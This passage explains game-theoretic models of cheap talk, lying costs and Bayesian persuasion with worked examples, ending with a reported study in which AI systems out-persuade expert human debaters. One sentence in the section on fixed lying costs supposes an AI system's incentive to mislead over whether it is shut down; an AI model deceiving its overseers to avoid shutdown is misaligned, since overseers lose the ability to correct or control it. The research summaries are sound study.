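Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, offer a test that explains why some information passes under a huge commission but none under the opposed contract. The test covers cases with two possible states. For each action, they calculate how much each side's payoff changes from one state to the other. In a year when North is better, the client earns $6,000 more from North and $6,000 less from South than in a year when South is better. The adviser on commission earns $600 more from North and $600 less from South, so his payoffs move in the same direction as the client's. His commission is the same in both kinds of year,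 so its size doesn't affect the comparison. Under the opposed contract, his payoffs move the opposite way. Lyu and Suen prove that when the two sides' changes run in opposite orders across the actions, no information can pass, even if both sides rank the actions identically in one of the states.

This is a problem for C, which compares rankings only within each state, because Lyu and Suen's test depends on changes between states.

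### Common interest in random games

Even so, C is a good predictor across large numbers of games. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated games with three equally likely states, three possible messages and three possible acts, drawing every payoff at random from the whole numbers from 0 to 99. They sampled 1,500 games at each of the ten values C can take in such games, then used a program to search each game for an equilibrium in which the listener's acts vary with the state. Only the speaker can see the state, so the acts can vary with it only if the speaker's messages are informative and the listener uses them.

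The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. It stayed below 100% even at C = 1, because in some games one act is best in every state and the listener doesn't need advice. The search could miss equilibria, so the shares may be too low. The games also had random payoffs, so they may not resemble the situations in which people or machines give advice.

At C = 0, where speaker and listener rank the acts in opposite order in every state, they still found a few games with informative messages. They constructed a simple example, with the speaker's payoff first in each cell:

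| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In equilibrium, the speaker sends a first message in state 1, a second message in state 3, and either of them with equal probability in state 2. The listener answers the first message with act 1. A listener certain that the state was 1 would prefer act 3, which yields 6 instead of 5, but act 3 yields nothing in state 2. The listener answers the second message with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

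Neither side gains from this apparent communication between enemies. The speaker averages 3 and the listener 3⅓, the same as if the listener ignored every message and always chose act 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez point out that the equilibrium is also fragile, because one side can abandon it without lowering its own payoff. Some of their other cases were less fragile. They do not claim that informative equilibria exist in constant-sum games, which are a stricter kind of conflict than C = 0.

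An equilibrium may exist without anyone reaching it. A second study in *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) simulated large populations of speakers and listeners, each following a fixed rule, in which rules that earned more than average became more common. The study used 1,000 random starting points for each of 1,500 games at each level of C, or 15 million simulations in all. The share of runs that ended with informative messages again rose with C, and these shares had a correlation of 0.999 with those in the first study.

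At C = 0, about ten thousand runs, no more than about 2% of the total, ended with informative messages. In most of these, the populations cycled. Listeners learned to use a message to the speakers' disadvantage, speakers changed what they sent to exploit that response, and listeners adjusted again. None of the runs was settling into an informative equilibrium. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith reran the simulations with a rule of change that also included random mutation, communication at C = 0 disappeared entirely.

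The cycles show one way deception can be useful between opponents. A listener who always learns what a message means after a delay can be fooled repeatedly. The Crawford–Sobel model has no such delay.

### Aumann's stag hunt

So far, the reason to mislead has come from disagreement about what the listener should do. The economist Robert Aumann used a version of a game called the stag hunt to show that such a reason can exist even between agents who want the same outcome. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which one can catch alone. A's payoff comes first:

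| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A and B both most prefer to hunt the stag together. But hunting stag is risky, and A should do it only if the chance that B joins in is at least 7/8.

Suppose A can tell B before they hunt, "I will hunt stag." If A means it, he wants B to believe him. If A has decided to play safe and hunt hare, he still wants B to believe him, because he gets 8 when B hunts stag and 7 when B hunts hare. A would say the same thing either way, so Aumann concluded that B learns nothing from it. If B believed the lie and hunted stag, A would gain only 1 and B would lose 7.

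This is a mixed-motive game under the definitions used here, because the hunters disagree about the outcomes in which they do different things. The correlation between their payoffs is −0.28. But the lie helps A only because he is playing safe, presumably out of doubt about B, and it has little to do with the hunters wanting different ends. If A were sure that B believed him, he would do better to keep his word and get 9.

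The order of events therefore matters. If A speaks before choosing, he has a good reason to follow through once he expects B to trust him, but if he has already set off after the hare, he has nothing left to gain from honesty. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument in the laboratory and found strong coordination on the better outcome when players sent their message before choosing. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, also found that talking helped players coordinate, but agreements were fragile when each player cared which action the other took, as Aumann had argued. These experiments suggest that a reason to mislead makes such promises less reliable but not worthless.

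### Talking about several issues at once

In the Crawford–Sobel model, a large enough bias ends communication. That conclusion depends on there being only one thing to talk about.

Suppose a seller has two products, each with a quality that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A buyer spends on each product an amount equal to its expected quality, and the seller wants the buyer to spend as much as possible. Praise for a single product is uninformative, because the seller would give it whatever the quality. But if he says that A is better than B, and the buyer believes him, the buyer expects a quality of ⅔ from A and ⅓ from B. If he says that B is better, these expectations are reversed. Total spending is 1 in both cases, so he has no reason to lie. The buyer's average squared error in estimating each product's quality falls by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

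Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh proved a general version of this in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010). If the seller earned twice as much on A, he would always say that A was better, and the buyer would learn nothing from a simple comparison. But they show that some comparison that weighs the two products differently would earn the seller the same whichever answer he gave. This holds as long as the buyer knows what the seller stands to gain and that gain depends only on what the buyer believes.

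With two advisers, a listener can learn even more. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), the economist Marco Battaglini studied experts who know the same facts but have different biases. If one is biased only about road spending and the other only about school spending, the listener can ask the first about schools and the second about roads. Neither has a reason to lie about the question he gets, however strong his bias about the other one. The method fails if both experts are biased in the same direction, because both are then unbiased on the same questions and the listener has nobody to ask about the rest.

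A large conflict of interests therefore doesn't prevent honest communication if the listener can find questions on which the speaker has nothing to gain by lying. If the adviser earned his $800 on either fund, he would tell a client truthfully which fund was better, although he would never recommend the deposit. The original contract pays him only for selling South, so he has a reason to lie when he compares the funds.

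## How much divergence makes a lie worth its cost

The adviser in the Crawford–Sobel model is worse off for being free to mislead, because the client knows the adviser's bias and corrects for it. With a client who believes whatever he says, the adviser can bring about any investment he likes, so he only has to decide whether the benefit of lying outweighs the possible harm to himself.

### What a believed lie gains

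The speaker, here an adviser, still has a loss of (action − state − b)². If he names the right amount, the client invests it and the adviser's loss is b². If he overstates the amount by b and the client invests what he says, his loss is zero. The lie gains him b², so halving the divergence b cuts the gain to a quarter.

Suppose the adviser's loss is $10,000 times the squared distance, with distances still measured as shares of the $100,000 range. A lie then gains him $64 if his bias is $8,000, $16 if it is $4,000 and $4 if it is $2,000. Halving the bias cuts the gain to a quarter because a less biased adviser wants to move the investment by less and also gains less from each dollar of the move. He gains less per dollar because honest advice already leaves the client close to what he wants.

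### Fixed costs and the square-root threshold

Suppose that any lie, large or small, has a 1% chance of coming to light and that the penalty is $2,500. The expected cost, c, is then $25, or 0.0025 in the model's units. Lying pays only if b² is greater than c, so the bias has to exceed the square root of c, which is 0.05, or $5,000. An adviser with a bias of $4,000 stays honest, while one with a bias of $6,000 overstates by the full $6,000, because a smaller lie would cost him just as much.

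In general, the condition is

b > √(chance of detection × penalty / stakes)

where the stakes are the $10,000 that multiplies the squared distance. Quadrupling the penalty only doubles the threshold, to $10,000, and quadrupling the stakes halves it, to $2,500. A small bias can therefore be enough for a lie when a lot depends on the answer. The formula also assumes that the speaker's gain shrinks with the bias, which fails when the decision is all-or-nothing, such as whether to shut an AI down.

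The square root comes from the squared losses. If the adviser's loss rose in proportion to the distance, a lie would gain him b and the threshold would be c itself. In the choice between the funds North and South, the threshold also rises by the full cost of the lie. When North is better, a lie to a trusting client changes the adviser's pay from $1,000 to $400 plus his commission. A lie that costs nothing therefore pays if the commission is more than $600, and one with an expected cost of $250 pays if it is more than $850, so the $800 commission would no longer be enough. Because the client has only a few options, a commission below $600 changes what the adviser earns but not which fund he wants the client to buy.

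### Costs that grow with the lie

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes three sources of lying costs. Audits may catch a false report, falsifying figures takes time and money, and many people dislike lying. All three can depend on the size of the lie. The paper assumes that each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. This would be true if, for example, auditors caught a fixed share of lies and penalties rose more than proportionally with the size of the misstatement.

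Suppose that overstating by x carries a penalty of kx² for the speaker. With a credulous listener, he minimizes his total loss, (x − b)² + kx², by choosing x = b/(1 + k). He then gains b²/(1 + k) compared with telling the truth. If k is 1, he exaggerates half as much as he would without a penalty and gains half as much. If k is 3, both fall to a quarter of their levels without a penalty.

However large k is, the adviser gains from some lying at any divergence, because a small exaggeration costs him almost nothing and still moves the listener in the direction he wants. The following table gives his net gain from his best lie, with the same stakes as before. A negative figure means that he does better by telling the truth.

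| Bias | No cost | Fixed cost of $25 | Growing cost, k = 1 | Both costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4 | −$21 | $2 | −$23 |
| $4,000 | $16 | −$9 | $8 | −$17 |
| $5,000 | $25 | $0 | $12.50 | −$12.50 |
| $8,000 | $64 | $39 | $32 | $7 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $75 | $50 | $25 |

With both costs, the threshold is √(c(1 + k)), or about $7,100. When the speaker can exaggerate by any amount, a threshold therefore requires a fixed cost, or at least a marginal cost that starts above zero. For instance, if each unit of exaggeration costs r, lying pays only when b exceeds r/2.

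The quadratic cost is a common assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) applies it to attacks on computer systems, such as feeding a drone false GPS coordinates, where k reflects the effort and resources needed for the forgery. The targets in that paper are strategic and can also investigate, so the attacker's problem is harder than the one here.

When the listener chooses between two options, a useful lie has a minimum size, because the speaker has to move the listener past the point where the decision changes. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) defines a speaker's "reach" as the misreport whose cost equals his gain from getting his way. Suppose a supplier earns $400 if a trusting buyer accepts a product, and overstating its quality by x points costs the supplier $4x². The reach is then 10 points, so the supplier would profit from lying about a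 product 6 points below the buyer's standard but not about one 12 points below.

Vaccari studies two speakers who know the facts, want opposite decisions and advise a strategic listener. Both sometimes misreport the facts, but they always tell the truth when one option is far enough ahead of the other. So even speakers with a lasting conflict of interest might lie only when the decision is close.

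### When only some listeners are credulous

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) includes both credulous and strategic listeners in one model. Its motivating example is stock analysts whose firms profit from optimistic recommendations, which mislead some investors more than others.

Suppose an analyst makes a forecast to a large market and cares only about the average investment, which she wants to be too high by an amount b. A share q of the investors are credulous, and the rest know how she exaggerates. In equilibrium she overstates the truth by b/q. If b is $4,000 and one investor in ten is credulous, she overstates by $40,000. The credulous investors invest $40,000 too much, the others subtract $40,000 and invest the right amount, and the average is too high by the $4,000 she wanted.

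As long as her forecasts have no upper limit, the analyst gets her ideal result however few of the investors are credulous. Each credulous investor loses (b/q)², so the fewer there are, the more each one loses. The average loss across all investors is b²/q. If one investor in ten is credulous, that average is ten times what it would be if everyone believed her.

In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues compute, a speaker also overstates by b/q when he has a single listener who he thinks is credulous with probability q. A strategic listener works out the truth and does less than the speaker wants, while a credulous one does more. Overstating further would bring the strategic listener closer to what the speaker wants, but it would make the credulous one overshoot by even more.

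His expected loss is b²(1/q − 1). If he could only tell the exact truth and the listener knew it, his loss would be b², so the freedom to lie is worth b²(2 − 1/q) to him:

| Chance that the listener is credulous | Overstatement | Value of the freedom to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | b | b² |
| 80% | 1.25b | 0.75b² |
| 50% | 2b | 0 |
| 20% | 5b | −3b² |

The sign of this value depends only on the probability that the listener is credulous. There is a gain if that probability is above one-half and a loss if it is below, and greater divergence makes either one larger. The cutoff of one-half is specific to this equilibrium, and Kartik and colleagues point out that there may be others in which the speaker does better. They also note that no listener actually has to be credulous, because the speaker behaves the same way if he wrongly believes that the listener might be.

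One conclusion concerns rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business. If every investor were strategic, the conflict of interest would only make the bank's advice less informative, and the bank would have its own reasons to remove the conflict. If some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from the conflict and may not remove it unless a regulator forces it to.

### Costly lies that fool nobody

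Now suppose that lying has the growing cost kx², the listener is fully strategic, and states range from zero to infinity. Kartik and colleagues find that the overstatement rises toward b/k as the state increases, but the listener always works out the truth.

An adviser exaggerates more when his client expects it. If k is 0.1 and the bias is $4,000, he overstates by about $3,600 to a client who believes him and by up to $40,000 to one who expects exaggeration. He gains nothing from the larger lie, but he can't stop, because the client would discount an honest figure too and invest far too little.

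*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the same problem when the state cannot exceed 1, which limits how much a speaker can exaggerate when the state is high. Below some cutoff, each state leads to a different claim, so the listener learns the state exactly. Above the cutoff, speakers make the highest possible claim, and the listener learns much less.

With a bias of $25,000, cheap talk conveys nothing. If k is 1, the paper's equations give a cutoff of about $66,000. An adviser who knows that the right amount is $66,000 claims roughly $90,000, and the client correctly infers the right amount. If the right amount is above the cutoff, the adviser claims $100,000 and the client invests about $83,000. The client's expected loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.083 without advice.

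The cost of lying also raises the bias at which communication stops, from 1/4 to 1/4 + k in the equilibria the paper examines. Its numerical work suggests that once k reaches 1/4, the client does better at any bias by listening to the adviser than by letting him choose the investment. With free messages, letting the adviser choose is better whenever the bias is below 1/4.

The paper shows that a probability q of facing a credulous listener has the same effect as a cost of lying with intensity k = q/(1 − q), so an even chance corresponds to k = 1. But if the listener already knew the state, a speaker with a cost of lying would tell the truth, while one facing a possibly credulous listener would still overstate by b.

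### Penalties for lying and penalties for deceiving

All these costs depend on what the speaker says. One could instead penalise him for what the listener ends up believing, and Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the two kinds of penalty have opposite effects.

Their speaker always wants the listener to think better of her. A job applicant, for example, knows her ability, but her credentials measure it imperfectly. A lying cost, c, penalises her for departing from what the credentials literally show. A deception cost, e, penalises her for leaving the employer with a wrong estimate of her ability. Suppose that ability and the error in the credentials vary equally across applicants. Their formulas then give these results, with exaggeration in standard deviations of ability:

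| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Share of the variation in ability that the employer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 62% |

Adding the deception cost makes applicants correct for credentials that misrepresent them. They exaggerate more on average, but the employer expects the exaggeration and subtracts it. Raising the lying cost then removes most of the exaggeration, but it also makes applicants stick more closely to their credentials, even when those are wrong, so the employer learns less.

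Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the least costly way to convey nearly all the information is to penalise deception heavily and tolerate some lying. In theory, a tiny lying cost c would inform the listener even better, since communication becomes almost perfect as c approaches zero. But the exaggeration and its total cost to the speaker would then grow without limit, and a speaker who could stay silent probably would. Deception is also harder to police than lying, because a court or an auditor has to establish what the listener understood as well as what the speaker said.

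### Lies between enemies

In a constant-sum game, a strategic listener gains nothing from listening, so nobody can fool him with words. Yet enemies do fool each other, as in 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. Crawford (2003) starts from this example in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*. He explains that some players are less than fully rational and that the rational ones take this into account.

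A simplified version of the game, with invented numbers, shows when lying works. An attacker announces which of two beaches it will attack, then attacks either that one or the other. The attack succeeds only if the defender is at the wrong beach. If the defender is certain to be strategic, the announcement carries no information, both sides choose a beach at random, and the attack succeeds half the time.

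Now suppose there is some chance that the defender is credulous and goes wherever the attacker says:

- If the chance is 40%, the lie gains nothing. A strategic defender who hears "Calais" goes there one time in six, which brings the overall chance that someone is defending Calais to 40% + 60% × ⅙ = 50%. The attacker can't do better than choose at random.
- If the chance is 80%, a strategic defender can no longer make up for the credulous one. The attacker always says "Calais" and goes to Normandy, and the attack succeeds 80% of the time. A strategic defender is waiting in Normandy.

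The first result shows that a few credulous opponents may not be enough, because strategic defenders can protect them without meaning to. This protection works only if the attacker doesn't know which kind of defender he faces. If he knew the defender was credulous, he would succeed every time. The second result matches one of Crawford's main findings, that in some cases rational players exploit less rational ones but are not fooled themselves.

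### How people lie in experiments

A speaker who cared only about money would lie whenever the gain exceeded the expected penalty. In the laboratory, where the penalty is often zero, many people tell the truth anyway.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites an experiment that the economist Uri Gneezy published in 2005. Gneezy paired people in a game where one could earn more by lying, at the other's expense. He varied how much the liar gained and the other person lost, and compared lying with a choice that led to the same payments without a lie. People were less likely to take the selfish payment if they had to lie for it, so they considered more than the money. They lied more when they stood to gain more, and less when the other person stood to lose more.

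Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik later argued that the data do not show people weighing each lie in this way. The results also fit a population with only two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the outcome. Suppose half of all people never lie. If 60% would take a dollar from a stranger when they could do so without lying, 30% will lie for it. If only 40% would take the dollar when the stranger loses ten, 20% will lie. Lying falls by a third as the harm rises, even though nobody's attitude to lying has changed.

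How much divergence it takes for someone to lie depends on whether their reluctance is fixed or grows with the size of the lie. A person who never lies in effect has a fixed reluctance that outweighs any payment on offer. Someone whose reluctance grows with the size of the lie would tell a small lie at almost any level of goal divergence. An experiment with only one possible lie can't distinguish these two kinds of people, because participants can't choose a smaller lie.

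Games that allow lies of different sizes suggest that people differ in how much they are willing to lie. In one ten-round game, about 35% of the players lied as much as they could in at least eight of the rounds, 24% consistently told smaller lies, and 20% cheated in no more than two rounds. Other experimenters have found that people are more averse to large lies than to small ones. No single threshold would describe such a group, because with the same bias and penalty, some would lie fully, some partly and some not at all.

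The effect of higher stakes is less clear than the formulas imply. Gerlach and colleagues pooled many experiments in 2019 and found that more money increases dishonesty in games with another player but not in solitary tasks, such as reporting a private die roll for a reward. One explanation is that people also fear looking like liars. Agne Kajackaite and Gneezy found that lying increased with the payment once they removed the risk of exposure. The comparison between solitary tasks and games with another player is hard to interpret, though, because a lie to another player also changes how much that player earns, and people may care about that for its own sake.

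Experiments on advice with biased speakers are closer to the Crawford–Sobel model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites Cai and Wang (2006) for overcommunication, which means that speakers reveal more than the equilibrium allows. Kartik and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that listeners vary in how well they see through a message. Reluctant liars and trusting listeners can each explain why more information gets through than the theory predicts. Fewer lies are worth telling if speakers are reluctant to lie, but if listeners are trusting, a speaker without scruples can expect to gain close to the full b².

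## Persuasion as interests move apart

The advisers and analysts described so far knew the facts before they spoke, so listeners had to decide whether to believe them. A persuader can also act earlier, by choosing what evidence to gather. A drug company chooses which trials to fund, and a prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that such choices can benefit the persuader even when the listener knows the persuader's motives and draws the right conclusions from the evidence. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

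### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation in advance, the judge sees what he has chosen, and the law requires him to report the result in full.

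Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts as follows:

- With no investigation, she acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent.
- With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants.
- With the investigation that suits the prosecutor best, she convicts 60. It points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for a conviction.

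The judge isn't fooled, because she knows that half the people she convicts are innocent. But she can't tell which half, and acquitting them all would be no better. With the slanted test she gets 70 verdicts right, 30 convictions and 40 acquittals. She would also get 70 right by acquitting every defendant, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

The slanted test works because the prosecutor loses nothing when it clears a defendant, whom the judge would have acquitted anyway. Averaged over all results, the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty has to equal the 30% she started with. The test leaves her at zero in four cases out of ten, which allows it to leave her at 50% in the other six. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the best test for the sender generally has this form. The receiver is certain she is right when she takes the action the sender likes least, and only just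 willing to act when she does something he likes better. A car salesman might likewise tell some buyers frankly that a model isn't for them, which makes the others just confident enough to buy it.

*Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) found a similar result for a sender who controls only the timing of true reports. He sends good news promptly and bad news just often enough to keep the receiver listening, and the receiver ends up no better off than if she had ignored him. A second sender with the opposite interests can make her better off, but the second sender sometimes does best by staying silent.

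### The geometric solution

One can find the best test in any such problem by plotting the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 until the judge's belief in guilt reaches 50%, then jumps to 1 and stays there. A test that leads to two possible beliefs gives him a weighted average of the payoffs at those beliefs. On the graph, this average lies on the straight line between the two points, directly above the judge's initial belief.

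The best he can do is therefore the height of the concave closure, Kamenica and Gentzkow's term for the lowest curve that stays on or above the graph and never bends upward. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from zero to 50%, so its height at 30% is 0.6. Full disclosure is best for a sender whose graph bends upward everywhere, because the line between the two extremes lies above the graph, while silence is best if the graph bends downward everywhere.

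### From shared to opposed interests

A prosecutor who cares only about convictions still agrees with the judge that guilty defendants should be convicted. They disagree only about innocent ones. To vary how far their interests diverge, suppose the prosecutor puts weight w on correct verdicts and 1 − w on convictions.

- Full disclosure makes every verdict correct and convicts 30% of defendants, so it pays w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.7w.
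- The slanted test makes 70% of verdicts correct and convicts 60% of defendants, so it pays 0.7w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.1w.
- Silence makes 70% of verdicts correct and convicts nobody, so it pays 0.7w.

The slanted test pays more than full disclosure as long as w is below one-half. The last row of this table adds a prosecutor with opposed interests, who gets 1 for every wrong verdict:

| Prosecutor's goal | Silence | Slanted test | Full disclosure |
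|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts only (w = 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| w = 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| w = 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Convictions only (w = 0) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Wrong verdicts only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

If the prosecutor and the judge have common interests, persuading her means informing her. When their interests are opposed, the prosecutor can't do better than silence, because the judge is free to ignore information and so can only gain from it. In the last row, the slanted test does as well for the prosecutor as silence only because it is worthless to her. Selective disclosure beats both full disclosure and silence only when their interests are partly aligned.

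The threshold is one-half because the prosecutor gains 1 − w and loses w when one more innocent person is convicted. Once w exceeds one-half, he would rather see innocent people acquitted. He still gets more from a correct conviction than from a correct acquittal, but he and the judge now agree on every verdict once they know the facts, so he has no reason to hide anything. The threshold is the same for any share of guilty defendants below half, but it depends on the units. If each conviction were worth 10 points to him instead of 1, w would have to exceed 10/11, or about 0.91, before he stopped slanting.

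In the Crawford–Sobel model of advice, by contrast, even a one-dollar bias ruled out exact honesty. One difference is that the judge has only two options, which is enough to make small divergences harmless. If w is above one-half, the prosecutor would tell the truth even if nothing bound him to. The same can happen with investment advice if the right amount is always a multiple of $10,000 and the client can invest only in such multiples. An adviser who wants $4,000 more than the right amount ends up $4,000 below his ideal if he is honest and $6,000 above it if he talks the client into investing another $10,000. He therefore tells the truth, as he would with any bias below $5,000.

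The other difference is the prosecutor's commitment to report what he finds. An adviser in the Crawford–Sobel model would also gain by committing to report exactly what he knows. No other disclosure rule would serve him better, however large his bias, because no rule can raise the client's average investment.

### Whether closer interests mean more disclosure

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never does worse when the receiver's preferences move closer to his own, but he can reveal either more or less information. He has reason to reveal more because the receiver will respond to information more as he would like, and reason to reveal less because the receiver needs less convincing.

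The prosecutor example can show either effect, depending on whose goals change. The prosecutor eventually reveals everything as his goals move toward the judge's, but she learns less as hers move toward his. If she is willing to convict at a 40% chance of guilt, he can use a test that points to 45 of the innocent defendants, and she convicts 75 people. If she is willing to convict at 30%, she convicts everyone without any evidence. He is then better off than ever, but being able to persuade her gains him nothing.

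Another of their examples shows that some kinds of disagreement don't affect disclosure. A politician wants to set a policy at the right level, which a study could reveal. The lobbyist who might fund the study wants a weighted average of the right level, with weight α, and a fixed, extreme target, with weight 1 − α. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and the level they want.

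When the right level is one unit higher, the lobbyist wants the policy to be α units higher. A politician who has read the study raises it by a full unit, 1 − α more than he wants, and one who hasn't doesn't raise it at all, α less than he wants. The lobbyist therefore funds a fully revealing study if α is above one-half and no study if it is below. A partly revealing study is never better for him than the better of these two options. How extreme his target is doesn't matter, because no study can change the average policy. As in Lyu and Suen's test for cheap talk, the result depends on how the two sides' payoffs change with the facts.

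In this model, an industry would never have a reason to fund a slanted study. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies often do seem to favour the industry. They suggest this may be because the audience is not fully rational, sponsors can distort results afterwards, or real payoffs differ from those in the model.

Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, derived more general results for senders whose payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate of some quantity. They again plot the sender's payoff as a curve. One curve is "coarsely more convex" than another if it preserves every case in which the sender would rather split the receiver's estimate between two values than leave it anywhere in between. They prove that:

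- a sender whose curve becomes coarsely more convex never switches to a strictly less informative test
- adding any fixed multiple of the receiver's payoff to the sender's makes his curve coarsely more convex, and raising w in the prosecutor example has the same effect
- if there are only two possible states, such as guilt and innocence, the sender's new test is at least as informative as his old one.

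With more than two states, closer interests can lead to a test that reveals more about some states and less about others, so that neither it nor the original test is more informative overall. To rule this out, Curello and Sinander need a further condition, the crater property, which roughly requires any dip in the sender's curve to be wide and shallow with steep sides. The condition is demanding, but it holds in several standard applications. In one, a company marketing a new kind of gadget tells consumers more as its interests move closer to theirs. Curello and Sinander suggest that online customer ratings could bring these interests closer.

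A sender who cares about the receiver's payoff can reveal strictly less than one who doesn't care at all, if he gives less weight to each further improvement in it. Information raises her payoff on average but also makes it vary more, and he dislikes the variation.

### Persuaders who cannot commit

One objection is that few real persuaders can bind themselves as the prosecutor does. If a prosecutor who cares only about convictions could misreport the slanted test's result, he would report guilt every time. The judge would then ignore him, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero. His gain therefore depends on his commitment to report the result truthfully, much as a threat's success can depend on a commitment to carry it out.

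Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that commitment is common in institutions. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors already have their own reasons to disclose the rest. Schools fix grading policies in advance. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. A soft-drink company that runs a public taste test can't hide the result.

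They also show that the prosecutor can keep the same gain if he can withhold results but not falsify them, because a judge who knows which test the prosecutor ordered can treat his silence as a sign of innocence. Even without commitment, their model gives an upper limit on what a sender can gain by communicating with a rational receiver.

These replies are convincing for courts and drug trials but less so for private conversations. A salesman usually cannot show a customer the rule he uses to choose what to mention.

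Kamenica and Lin (2024) find that, in games with a finite number of actions, a sender values commitment only if he also values randomization. Unlike full disclosure and silence, the slanted test randomizes, because it points to some innocent defendants and not others when nothing distinguishes them. The prosecutor benefits from slanting only when w is below one-half, so commitment is valuable to him only then. For randomly drawn preferences, Kamenica and Lin calculate that commitment has no value in at least a quarter of cases with two actions and at least one case in 27 with three. The shares approach these minimums as the number of possible states grows.

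A weaker form of commitment is sometimes enough. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by tampering with messages while keeping the overall frequency of each message the same. If an outsider can't check any single case but can count how often the prosecutor's tests point to guilt, the prosecutor can't report guilt in more than 60% of cases. If he cares only about convictions, he also gains nothing by moving a report of guilt from one defendant to another. Lin and Liu prove that every disclosure policy is credible in this sense if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts. But the outsider needs many cases to count, so this doesn't help someone who has to persuade a stranger once.

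A sender who publicly commits to a test may still fail to persuade if he can misreport the result. Lyu and Suen study senders in this position. In their setting, a prosecutor with w below one-half would gain nothing from the test, because he would report guilt whatever it found. For some other preferences and starting beliefs, however, the sender chooses a more informative test than he would if he could also commit to honest reporting.

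Persuaders without commitment can still choose which facts to present, as the adviser did with his chart of South's best years. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who knows several true anecdotes and chooses one to pass on. He has no temptation to slant the choice when he and the receiver want the same thing, but the temptation grows as their preferences diverge, and a sufficiently extreme sender always picks the most extreme anecdote he knows. A receiver who knows his leanings corrects for them, so he doesn't shift her beliefs on average. But extreme anecdotes tend to convey the truth less precisely, which can leave both worse off.

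### AI systems against expert human persuaders

These models assume a receiver who weighs evidence perfectly. Experiments can measure how far a skilled persuader moves real people. The largest recent comparison of human and AI persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

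In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

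The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All the humans raised agreement compared with the control group, but the AI systems raised it more:

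| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them how well each conversation had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The 4.1-point lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment, and the equivalent lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

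The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, those that made more claims changed more minds.

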